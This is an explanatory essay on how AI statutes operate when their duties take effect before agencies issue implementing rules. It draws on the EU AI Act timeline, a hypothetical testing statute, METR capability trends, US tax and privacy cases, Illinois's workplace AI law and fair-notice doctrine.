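# Regulating AI when statutory duties take effect before their implementing rules

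## Why AI statutes can apply before their rules exist

Legislatures that regulate a technical subject usually state a duty in general terms and leave the details to others. A law on artificial intelligence (AI) might require companies to test their most capable models adequately before release, and direct a government agency to define adequate testing. The law normally also sets the date on which the duty begins. If the agency has not finished by then, companies must comply without an official explanation of what the duty requires. American agencies have missed deadlines for decades, in fields from pollution to food safety, and the same delays are now affecting the first AI laws.

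Implementing rules spell out what a statutory duty requires. They can be regulations, technical standards, codes of practice or official guidelines. The rulemaking gap is the period in which a duty applies, or was due to apply, while its implementing rules are missing.

In the United States, an agency usually writes such rules by "notice and comment". It publishes a proposal, collects public comments, reviews them, and publishes a final rule with legal force. This takes between one and two years on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, a 2018 report for Congress. The European Union splits the work between the European Commission, its executive, which writes guidelines and some binding rules, and European standards organisations, which write harmonised standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.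 General-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini, also have a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance some other way, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* explains. Without such documents, a company may still have to comply, but it must decide for itself what compliance requires.

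### Four dates

A statute of this kind has four key dates. On the day it enters into force, it becomes part of the law and the agency can start work, but companies usually have no duties yet. The agency must issue the rules by a set deadline, and companies must comply from the application date. Authorities can fine those who breach the statute only from the first day of penalties, which may be well after the application date.

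People often run these together. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* announced that the EU's AI Act was coming into force on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts entry into force at 1 August 2024, a year and a day earlier. What began in August 2025 was the application of the duties on general-purpose models, and even then only for new models, since older ones had until 2027. Fines came later still. The text of the Act's timing clause, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, leaves the article on fines for these providers out of the 2025 start. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) reports. It can now demand documents, examine models, and impose fines of up to €15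 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a full year, then, the duties applied and the Commission could fine nobody for breaking them. (The EU has moved the dates for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.)

The gap between the dates can be much longer than that. The REAL ID Act of 2005 set minimum standards for American identity cards. Sylvester (2024) notes in *Compelling Compliance* that the most recent date set for refusing non-compliant cards, 7 May 2025, was 17 years after the first compliance deadline.

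### One statute, worked twice

A hypothetical statute, the Model Testing Act, obliges every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) to test each new model adequately for dangerous capabilities before release. It also orders an agency to specify the tests within 12 months of the statute's entry into force. The duty applies from month 18, and fines become possible in month 24. One developer plans to release a model in month 20.

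| Month | Event | What the developer knows if the rules are on time | What it knows if they are 14 months late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Entry into force | The word "adequately" and the dates | The same |
| 12 | Deadline for the rules | Which tests to run and what counts as a dangerous result | That the agency is late, but not by how much |
| 18 | Application date | Whether its testing meets the rules | That it has a duty, whose content it must guess |
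| 20 | Planned release | That it has run the listed tests | That it has run some tests of its own choosing |
| 24 | First day of penalties | Whether it is exposed to a fine | That a fine is possible, but not for what |
| 26 | Late rules arrive | Nothing new | Whether the tests it chose in month 20 match the agency's |

If the rules are on time, the developer has six months to prepare before the duty applies and a year before anybody can fine it. If the rules are late, the developer faces an eight-month rulemaking gap and could be fined during the last two months.

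Whether the rules come out before the duties take effect matters as much as how late the rules are. If the agency had been five months late, its rules would have come out in month 17 and there would have been no gap, though the developer would have had one month to prepare instead of six. In month 12, the developer cannot tell how long the delay will be, and the agency may not know either. The developer must therefore either build a testing programme that the rules may make useless, or wait and perhaps have nothing in place by month 18.

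### Why legislatures fix the date anyway

A legislature could avoid this gap by starting the duty six months after the agency publishes the rules. But the agency would then decide when the duty begins, and if it never finished the rules, the duty would never apply.

Dates are also one of the few controls a legislature has. Legislators who do not know enough to write the rules themselves can still set a deadline for them, which is roughly how *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) explains the practice. Mastrodimos (2023) adds that a deadline moves a subject up the agency's list of priorities and holds the agency to the aims of the legislature that passed the law, even after that legislature has lost power. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies with a deadline act only a few months faster on average. A fixed application date adds pressure from companies,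 which want to know what rules will bind them. They may press the agency to hurry, but they may also press the legislature to postpone the date.

Applying a statute before its rules exist also protects the public while the agency writes them. A general duty to test already prohibits releasing a model with no testing, whatever methods the agency later chooses. Where public health is at stake, waiting for perfect rules leaves known harms unaddressed.

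Politics is another reason statutes can apply before their rules exist. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of congressional deadlines from 1995 to 2014, starts from the expectation that a party controlling both Congress and the presidency will demand rules quickly, to secure its policy before the next election changes who is in charge. Its introduction also cites an older finding that members of Congress time the positions they take to get credit for easy votes and limit the political damage from hard ones. An early date in a popular bill fits that pattern well, because the sponsors can announce protection by a certain day and leave an agency to make the awkward choices later about who must do what.

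### Why the rules run late

Some of the delay comes from the work itself. The agency has to consult, find or hire people who understand the subject, weigh conflicting interests, and draft language that will withstand challenge. Many American deadlines allow 12 to 24 months, about as long as an average rulemaking takes, so a good share of rules would miss them even at a normal pace. Shorter deadlines are also common. *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015), from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, gives two strongest reasons for lateness: deadlines are unrealistic, and an agency that misses them faces few consequences.

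Staff shortages make the delay worse. A deadline does not give an agency the specialists it lacks, and Wu (2025), who describes deadlines as "sticks", argues that incentives suit such agencies better. The EU has had a similar problem with naming regulators. Member states were supposed to have named the authorities that would supervise the AI Act by the time the first general-purpose duties applied in August 2025, but CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reported that many were expected to miss the date.

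An agency that expects a lawsuit takes longer to publish a rule because it compiles a more extensive record first, and an agency that loses in court has to redo part of the work. Lobbying can also slow an agency, and the Congressional Research Service lists capture by special interests among the causes of delay, along with administrative error and mismanagement.

Agencies sometimes delay rules on purpose, and more staff would not fix that kind of delay. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) analysed more than 11,000 rules from 150 American bureaus and found evidence that agencies rush to finalise rules when the political climate suits them and hold rules back when it does not, hoping it will improve.

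### What AI adds

AI models change a good deal in two years, so rules that arrive two years late may describe them poorly. This is less of a problem for products that change slowly, such as ladders. The best-known attempt to measure how fast AI models change comes from METR, a non-profit that tests them. METR gives models a large set of tasks, estimates how long each task takes a human expert, and calculates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

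At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. It doubles about 6.7 times during a 24-month rulemaking, growing roughly a hundredfold, and 3.3 times during a 12-month rulemaking, growing about tenfold. During the hypothetical statute's 14-month delay alone, it grows by a factor of 15.

These multiples are very sensitive to the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But a 10% error either way in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the 24-month multiple anywhere between about 67 and 170. The recent pace also may not last. METR (2026), written in January by one of the original study's main authors, gave the long-run trend as one doubling every six to seven months.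 At that rate, the two-year increase would be eleven- to sixteenfold.

A hundredfold increase in time horizon also doesn't mean that AI is a hundred times more capable, let alone a hundred times more dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The measure also requires success only half the time, which is a low bar for work that has to be right. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of its tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work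 that is harder to verify.

AI agents' results on real work are more mixed. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) calculates that time horizons projected from METR's chart, at 80% success, are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed inside the company. (Naam's projection relies on a separate index of model capability, so it is not a direct comparison with METR's measurements.) Models are weaker still on tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff scored AI-designed evaluations and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But even on these tasks, the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to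 "borderline above the bar" in one year, which is a short time for a rulemaking.

The measure is therefore far more relevant to some duties than to others. It is fairly useful to a legislature considering laws on AI-assisted hacking or AI that speeds up AI research, because these are close to the tasks METR uses, but it is of very little use for a law on automated hiring. It does not cover how people will use a model or what safeguards surround it. It does support the narrower claim that the models on sale when a rule comes out will differ greatly from the ones the agency studied when it began.

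That point counts against detailed rules as well as late ones. If an agency had made METR's own test suite the official method, it would have needed a second rulemaking to replace it. By May 2026 METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November update had to add much longer tasks. Under the Model Testing Act, even rules issued on time are a year old when penalties begin.

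### Paralysis and empty compliance

A rulemaking gap can cause two opposite problems. One is paralysis, in which lawful activity, or the law itself, stops because nobody knows what the duty requires. The developer in the example might shelve its month-20 release even though its testing would have satisfied the rules that came out in month 26. Or the legislature might suspend the duty, as Colorado's did when it postponed the start of its 2024 AI law before any of the duties applied.

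Empty compliance means meeting a duty on paper, or claiming that it doesn't apply, without acting as the law intended. A less careful developer could run one easy test, file a single page as its evaluation and release its model on schedule. It could also claim that its model is not a frontier model, which would be hard to disprove until the agency defines the term.

Before the rules exist, two competitors can read the same sentence of a statute differently. A careful company may hold back and lose the sale to one that settles for a one-page evaluation. Heavy fines during this period would give the careful company more reason to hold back, while a promise of no fines would benefit its competitor.

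## When a statutory duty binds without its implementing rules

Whether a statutory duty to test AI models binds developers before the agency defines adequate testing depends mostly on how the legislature worded the duty. If the duty already binds, a developer that releases an untested model because the agency has not yet defined adequate testing may be breaking the law.

A self-executing duty binds through the text of the statute alone, so a court can find a breach even if no agency has issued a rule. A delegated duty has no enforceable content until the agency issues a rule. The Model Testing Act's duty to test "adequately" is self-executing, so a developer that releases an untested model in month 20 has broken the law. If the legislature had instead told developers to carry out "the tests that the agency prescribes", the same release would not have broken the law, because the agency had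 prescribed no tests by then.

Many statutes contain duties of both sorts, and a duty that binds from the text alone can still leave its details to an agency. (California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, relies mostly on self-executing duties.)

American courts have worked out much of the difference in tax cases. Hundreds of provisions in the federal tax code, perhaps thousands, authorise the Secretary of the Treasury to write regulations, and the Secretary has never written some of them. Taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) then argue in court about whether a provision has any effect without its regulations.

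### Wording that makes a duty conditional

Courts start with the statute's text, which sometimes decides the question. One provision limited certain investors' deductions "only to the extent provided in regulations", which the Treasury had proposed but not finished. In *Alexander v. Commissioner* (1990) the IRS itself argued that the limit did not yet apply, although this cost it money, and the court agreed unanimously. A taxpayer's petition to the Supreme Court, published by Tax Notes as *Supreme Court Asked to Review Variable Prepaid Forward Contracts Case* (2019), traces this approach to *Dunlap v. United States* (1899). In that case Congress had offered a rebate of the tax on alcohol under regulations that the Treasury never wrote, and a manufacturer who sought the rebate lost.

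Other wording is harder to interpret. The U.S. Tax Court's *15 West 17th Street LLC v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2016) concerned a company that gave a charity a permanent right to prevent changes to a historic building in New York and claimed a $64.49 million tax deduction for the gift. To deduct a gift of $250 or more, a donor needs a letter from the charity stating whether the donor received anything in return, and this charity's letter left that out. The statute waived the letter if the charity reported the same information to the IRS "in accordance with such regulations as the Secretary may prescribe", but the Secretary had prescribed none. In 2014, with the dispute already in court, the charity amended its old tax return to add the missing statement.

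The majority held that the alternative reporting scheme did not exist without the regulations, and wrote that a court trying to imagine the missing regulations "would be shooting in the dark". Because Congress had written "may", and "shall" in the next subparagraph, the Secretary could choose to have no such scheme. The history supported this reading. The Treasury proposed a scheme in 2015 and withdrew it within weeks of the comment deadline, after receiving about 38,000 comments, most of them hostile and many raising concerns about identity theft.

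### "Whether" or "how"

If Congress has ordered the Secretary to write regulations, a court may ask what the regulations were for. In *Estate of Neumann v. Commissioner* (1996), the U.S. Tax Court asked if the taxpayer needed them to know "whether" the tax applied or only "how" to calculate it.

Milada Neumann, a citizen and resident of Venezuela, died in July 1990 and left half her estate to two grandchildren. The estate included about $20 million of property in the United States, mainly art and a New York apartment. Since 1986 a federal tax had applied to bequests that skip a generation, and Congress had told the Treasury Secretary to write regulations applying it to foreigners living abroad. The Treasury proposed the regulations in December 1992 and finished them in December 1995, but neither version applied retroactively to 1990. The estate argued that the tax could not apply to it without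 regulations.

The court disagreed. Congress had already imposed the tax on bequests of this kind. The regulations only had to deal with allocation and calculation, which are difficult for foreigners because American estate tax covers only part of their property. The regulations therefore concerned "how" the tax applied, and the estate owed it.

The main argument for this approach is that an agency should not be able to repeal a statute by doing nothing. The Tax Court relied on this argument in *Occidental Petroleum Corp. v. Commissioner* (1984). Congress had ordered the Treasury Secretary to adjust a minimum tax for taxpayers whose tax breaks had saved them nothing. Eight years later the Secretary still had not issued regulations, so the court worked out the adjustment itself. In 1989 it did much the same for families who inherited farms through a company and had waited 13 years for regulations.

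But a mandatory "shall" does not always produce this result. David Hillman, a taxpayer in the Fourth Circuit case *Hillman v. Internal Revenue Service* (2001), owned a company that managed real estate for about ninety businesses in which he had a stake. The businesses paid his company management fees, so in effect he was paying part of the fees to himself. He and his wife deducted the fees paid from the fees received, and the IRS demanded about $604,000 more in tax for 1993 and 1994. The tax code barred the deduction, but it also ordered the Secretary of the Treasury to write regulations leaving some items out of the calculation. A congressional report gave the example of interest that people pay to themselves and said the Secretary could identify other cases.

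The Tax Court had allowed the deduction without the regulations, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. It held that the text of the prohibition was clear and that Congress had asked for an exception only for interest, leaving any others to the Secretary. The judges saw no reason why management fees deserved worse treatment than interest, but held that only Congress or the Secretary could correct the unfairness.

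| Wording about the regulations | Case | Result without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "only to the extent provided in regulations" | *Alexander* (1990) | The limit on deductions did not apply |
| "such regulations as the Secretary may prescribe" | *15 West 17th Street* (2016) | The alternative to the charity's letter was unavailable |
| "shall prescribe regulations under which" items "shall be properly adjusted" | *Occidental Petroleum* (1984) | The taxpayer received the adjustment |
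| "shall prescribe such regulations as may be necessary or appropriate" | *Neumann* (1996) | The tax applied |
| "shall prescribe such regulations as may be necessary or appropriate" | *Hillman* (2001) | The taxpayers received no exception |

The last two provisions use the same words, and in both cases the court applied Congress's general rule against the taxpayers. The Neumann estate still owed the tax although the tax's details were missing, and the Hillmans could not claim an exception that Congress had left to the Secretary. *Occidental Petroleum* fits this pattern less well because the taxpayer won relief, but the court found that Congress had already decided who should receive it.

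If courts treated AI statutes similarly, late rules could make a law stricter than its drafters intended. Suppose the Model Testing Act also let the agency exempt models used only for research. Until the agency issued its rules, the duty to test would bind everyone, including the university laboratories that the legislature expected the agency to exempt.

### Objections to the test

Judges can disagree about whether a provision raises a "whether" question or a "how" question. In the 2016 case, six of the seventeen judges dissented in an opinion by Judge Foley. They thought Congress itself had excused the donor from needing a letter and had only allowed the Secretary to specify how the charity should file its return. The majority accepted that reasonable people could differ about which kind of question the provision raised, and decided the case on the word "may" instead.

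Judge Holmes, who agreed with the majority, criticized the whole line of cases. He thought the Tax Court had built up "a series of imprecise tests" while ignoring general administrative law, which lets people ask a court to order a late agency to act. He argued that when Congress tells the Secretary to issue regulations, it is not telling judges to make them up. A court's guess at the content of missing regulations, which critics call a "phantom regulation", also skips the notice and comment that regulations normally go through.

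This objection has a good answer where the statute is already specific enough to apply. A judge who holds that releasing a wholly untested model breaches a duty to test is interpreting the statute rather than inventing a regulation. The objection is stronger if the judge must decide which tests would have been adequate, because the legislature gave that choice to the agency.

That difficulty did not arise in *Neumann* because the estate conceded that the tax covered the bequests and did not dispute the IRS's arithmetic. Many AI safety duties, however, are mostly about method. The choice of dangerous-capability tests is a "how" question, but labeling it that way does not tell a developer which tests to run. *Neumann* also concerned tax owed, and due process restricts punishing people for breaking unclear duties more tightly than collecting tax.

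### Whether a missed deadline postpones enforcement

An agency can also finish its rules late but before enforcement begins, leaving companies less time to prepare than the legislature planned. The leading recent example is *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in 2024.

In November 2020 California's voters approved Proposition 24, which expanded the state's privacy law and created an agency to enforce it. The measure required the agency to adopt final rules on 15 subjects by 1 July 2022. Most of the new law became operative on 1 January 2023, and enforcement could begin on 1 July 2023 for violations on or after that date. Businesses could therefore expect to have the final rules a year before enforcement began.

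The agency published its proposal on 8 July 2022, a week after the final rules were due. On 29 March 2023, nine months late, it obtained approval for rules on 12 of the 15 subjects, all but cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making. The delay left businesses three months to prepare instead of twelve.

The California Chamber of Commerce sued the next day. It asked the court to make the agency finish the remaining rules promptly and to suspend enforcement until a year after the whole set was complete. The trial judge found that the voters had intended at least a year between rules and enforcement, and delayed enforcement of each rule until 12 months after it became final. The agency therefore could not enforce the rules approved in March 2023 until 29 March 2024. The judge did not order the agency to finish the remaining rules.

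On 9 February 2024 the Court of Appeal reversed. The Chamber had asked for a writ of mandate, an order compelling a public body to do something the law clearly requires, so it had to show that the agency had a clear duty to wait a year. Proposition 24 set two dates a year apart, but nothing in it linked the start of enforcement to the completion of the rules. The year might equally have been meant to help businesses prepare or to give a new agency time to hire staff and set up procedures, and the official voter guide did not explain it. The court found none of the "explicit and forceful language" needed to create a mandatory duty.

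The drafters had a model for such language. A 2018 amendment to the earlier California privacy law barred the state's Attorney General from bringing enforcement actions until six months after publishing final rules or until 1 July 2020, whichever came first. The fixed date limited the delay, so enforcement could begin before the rules gained final approval in August 2020.

The Chamber lost, but businesses still gained some time because the agency had not asked the appeal court to suspend the trial judge's order. By the time the Chamber lost, the order had been in force for more than seven months and had only seven weeks left to run for the March 2023 rules.

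The decision does not establish that late rules can never delay enforcement. The disputed rules existed before enforcement began, so the court did not have to decide whether the agency could punish a business where no rules existed. For the three subjects that still lacked final rules, the agency had promised not to enforce the law until it adopted them. The court also left the trial judge free to consider ordering the agency to work faster, and noted that the Chamber had waited nine months after the missed deadline before suing. It did not decide whether a business seeking a delay must prove that the late rules had harmed it, and it did not discuss due process.

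### Three AI duties

Automated decision-making was one of the three subjects on which the California agency had no rules. Proposition 24 required the agency to write regulations giving consumers rights to opt out of automated decisions and to obtain information about them. This is a delegated duty, because the measure did not itself define those rights or say which decisions they covered. As of 1 July 2023, a business that ignored an opt-out request broke no rule on automated decisions because none existed, so the agency gave up very little by promising not to enforce.

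The agency completed those rules in September 2025, more than three years after the deadline. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Businesses already using the technology must comply from 1 January 2027, four and a half years after the rules were due. They must tell people before using it, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

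Illinois made a different choice in House Bill 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act and took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and it requires them to notify employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. The ban on discrimination can be applied without implementing rules, although employers may dispute particular cases, but the duty to give notice is harder to apply without them.

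The bill required the Illinois Department of Human Rights to adopt any rules necessary to implement it. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Illinois Proposed Notice Rules for Complying with Workplace AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, these were to include rules on the "circumstances and conditions that require notice", on its timing and on the means of giving it. Rules on timing and means determine how notice is given, while rules on circumstances come closer to determining whether it is required, because the department could decide that some uses of AI need none.

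The best reading is still that the duty binds without the rules, because the statute imposes it directly and does not make it conditional on what the department prescribes. An employer that uses AI to choose whom to dismiss and tells nobody has broken the duty on any sensible reading. It is less clear whether an employer has broken it if it mentions AI on page 40 of a staff handbook, or if its recruitment software merely sorts applications. Gage, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law* that the statutory definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence its surroundings.

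The Illinois Department of Human Rights discussed draft rules with interested groups shortly before the law took effect, but published its proposal only on 15 May 2026, more than four months after the duty began. Its page *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) invited comments until 29 June and announced a hearing for 10 June. The hearing did not take place. The law firm Seyfarth reported in *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) that the department had withdrawn the proposal by 8 June. The department set no new date. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, quotes its explanation that it needed "continued collaboration with other state agencies".

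Seyfarth advised employers that the statutory duties remained in force even though the form of a valid notice was unclear. This is a law firm's opinion, not a court ruling, but it matches the statute's text. The withdrawn proposal has no legal force, though it may help employers guess what the department wants. Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* notes that the amendment left the rules to an undefined future date, so employers cannot point to a missed deadline.

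The EU AI Act is clearer about whether its duties depend on further documents. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them, adopt measures against them, and test the system to find the most suitable measures. Harmonised standards would add detail, but they only make compliance easier to prove, so the duty binds without them.

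The Act as adopted in 2024 even covers cases where standards are missing. Providers of certain biometric systems may assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. If no standards exist and the Commission has not issued substitute specifications, providers must pay an independent body to assess them. This provision would make little sense if the duties lapsed without standards. The EU therefore postponed the high-risk duties as a policy choice, not because the Act's structure required it.

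European law recognises delegated duties. EU regulations normally apply without national legislation, but in *Monte Arcosu* (2001) the EU's Court of Justice held that companies could not rely on a provision of an agricultural regulation because it left a key definition to the member states and Italy had not supplied one. Article 9 has no such gap, although providers could still dispute much about what words such as "appropriate" require.

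| Duty | Effect without rules or standards | What stays uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, automated decisions | None | Everything, until the agency finished its rules |
| Illinois, notice of AI use | Employers must give notice | Which uses require notice, when and in what form |
| EU, risk management | Providers must manage risks once the duty applies | Which methods are good enough |

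### Who interprets the text in the meantime

A company's own lawyers interpret the duty first, because the company has to act before anyone sues it. The enforcing authority may then publish its view or bring a case, and a court's interpretation is final. In Illinois, the state's civil rights bodies and its courts fill these roles. In the EU, national authorities and courts will apply the risk-management duty in Article 9, and any national court can refer a question to the Court of Justice. A company may have to sell its product for a year or more before that court answers.

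Under *Chevron* (1984), federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered, even if they would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a federal statute means, including one on AI, although an agency's experience may persuade them. Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details, in which case a court checks that the agency has stayed within that power and reasoned properly.

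The end of *Chevron* deference in 2024 matters more once an agency issues its late rule than during the gap before it. Even before 2024, courts rarely owed that deference to interim guidance such as a letter or a list of answers on an agency's website. But in *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to adopt its own reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even after a court had read it differently. That decision rested on *Chevron*, so today a court may have already settled the question by the time a late agency issues its rule.

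Suppose a federal court decides in month 25 that a company is not a "frontier developer" under the Model Testing Act. If the Act expressly authorises the agency to define that term, the month 26 rules can still bring the company under the Act for future releases. If it does not, the court's reading will probably stand, and the agency will have to ask the legislature to change the definition. Whether the Act delegates a question to the agency also matters to a company deciding how to test. Because the Act orders the agency to specify the tests, a judge should give the agency's eventual list considerable weight. Until that list exists, the judge has only the word "adequately" and any evidence of good practice the parties present.

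## Fair notice and the limits on punishing unclear duties

Even when a duty binds without its implementing rules, a court may stop the government from punishing a company for breaking it. Suppose a developer releases a model in month 25 of the Model Testing Act, when fines are possible but the agency's list of tests is still a month away. The developer has run tests it chose itself, and the authority fines it because those tests were not "adequate". The developer answers that nobody had told it what adequate testing was.

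This is an appeal to fair notice, the principle that a government may not punish people under a law that did not let them know what it required. In the United States the principle comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Spelled out, the developer's argument has three premises:

1. A government may punish a company only if the company could have known what the law required.
2. A general word such as "adequately" does not tell a company what the law requires.
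3. Only the agency's rules would have told it.

If all of this is true, no fine is fair until the agency finishes its rules, however late they are. American courts accept that punishment requires notice, but they usually find that a general standard gives notice, at least when it regulates businesses. Fifty years of workplace-safety law also provide evidence that companies can learn what a duty requires without an agency's rules.

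### Protection against surprise

The leading modern case is about swearing and nudity on television. Federal law bans "indecent" broadcasts, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the ban, said in 2001 guidelines that a passing reference was less likely to be indecent than a repeated one. In 2002 and 2003, guests swore during live awards shows on Fox, and ABC showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds in a police drama. In 2004, in a case about a different network, the FCC announced that a single swear word could break the law. It then applied the new policy to the earlier broadcasts and fined ABC and its affiliates nearly $1.24 million.

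In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the FCC's orders for lack of fair notice. A punishment violates due process if the law fails to give "a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice" of what it prohibits, or is so loose that it invites selective enforcement. The FCC had not fined Fox and had promised not to hold the broadcasts against it later. The Court found this promise insufficient because the statute still allowed the FCC to count earlier offences when setting a fine, and because the findings could harm Fox's reputation. An AI authority that declared a developer in breach but waived the fine could face the same objection.

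*Fox* protects companies from an agency that changes its position. It is less useful in a rulemaking gap, when the agency may not have taken a position yet. The developer in month 25 would have a good case under *Fox* if the agency had published guidance accepting the developer's tests and then fined it for leaving out others.

*Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp.* concerned drug company representatives who visit doctors and encourage them to prescribe particular drugs. Drug companies had always treated these employees as "outside salesmen", who have no right to overtime pay, and for decades the Department of Labor had not objected. In 2009 the department argued for the first time, in a brief in another company's case, that the representatives did not qualify as salesmen. Two of SmithKline's representatives sued for back pay and relied on the department's reading.

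The U.S. Supreme Court (2012) refused to defer to that reading, which would have created "potentially massive liability" for conduct that came before it. The job was well known and about 90,000 people did it, so the Court concluded that the only plausible explanation for the department's inaction was that it had accepted the practice. The justices then interpreted the regulations for themselves and ruled for SmithKline.

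Because SmithKline had lacked notice, the department's reading got no special weight, but the company still needed the better interpretation to win. A developer in a rulemaking gap could expect similar treatment. If the agency's lawyers first announce in court that "adequately" includes a particular test, the judge need not defer to them but may still agree with them. The developer's position would also be very different from SmithKline's, because the agency would have been silent about a new statute for only a few months, while the department had been silent about a familiar job for decades.

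### Whether a general standard gives notice

Hackers broke into the computer systems of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times in 2008 and 2009. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, alleged that the hackers took payment card information from more than 619,000 people and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. The FTC had no general rule on cybersecurity, so it sued under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices. Wyndham argued that it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security measures the FTC expected.

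The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this defence in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Courts require that degree of certainty when they defer to an agency's interpretation, because an agency may choose a stricter reading than the best one, and its choice is hard to predict. But Wyndham itself insisted that the FTC had issued nothing that deserved deference. The judges therefore had to interpret the statute themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant.

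A company can demand more clarity from an agency's rules than from a statute alone, so, oddly, it can demand less while the rules are late than after the agency issues them.

A civil law that regulates business fails to give fair notice only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". The ban on unfair practices easily gave enough notice because Congress had added a test. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. A company can apply the test by comparing the harm its weak security might cause with the cost of improving that security. Even in close cases, a company has notice if it can "reasonably foresee that a court could construe its conduct" as a breach.

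Wyndham's alleged failings were clear-cut. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points and did not encrypt some customer files at all, not merely that its firewalls or encryption were weak. The FTC had also published a guidebook in 2007 that recommended such measures, and had filed complaints against other companies over similar failings. Neither was binding, but the Third Circuit thought they could have helped Wyndham see the danger, though it conceded that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read the complaints.

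Taken literally, the test would excuse nearly every vague law, because a cautious lawyer can foresee that a court *could* adopt almost any reading. The decision also came early in the case, when the judges had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, and they did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law. The statute in *Wyndham* was a century old, whereas "adequate" testing of AI models has no such history, and the Model Testing Act contains no cost-benefit test. *Wyndham* therefore supports action against a developer that ran no tests, but is much weaker support for fining one that ran respectable tests and left one out.

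### Vague orders

The FTC had less success against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. A file-sharing program installed on the billing manager's computer, against company policy, had exposed a file with personal information about 9,300 people. The FTC decided that the laboratory's data security was inadequate as a whole and ordered it to maintain a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

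In *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed that LabMD had broken the law but still cancelled the FTC's order requiring it to run a reasonable data-security programme. The judges imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order by claiming that the programme lacks some measure, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert disagrees. Nothing in the order shows which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a breach by the clear and convincing evidence that the law requires. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, and the court would end up managing the company's security. The penalty could be up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one.

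"Reasonable" is clear enough for a duty but too vague for an order because of when the FTC can impose fines. It generally cannot fine a company the first time it finds an unfair practice. It can seek fines from a company that knowingly breaks a specific rule, violates an order, or knowingly does what an earlier order against someone else condemned. A company therefore usually receives a more precise warning before it faces a fine, and a vague order would defeat the purpose of that warning.

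The Model Testing Act lets the authority fine a developer for breaching the general duty itself, without an intermediate step. This makes *Wyndham* a less secure precedent for AI fines than it appears. The Third Circuit did not know what remedy the FTC would obtain, and it noted that severe, "quasi-criminal" civil penalties can call for a stricter test.

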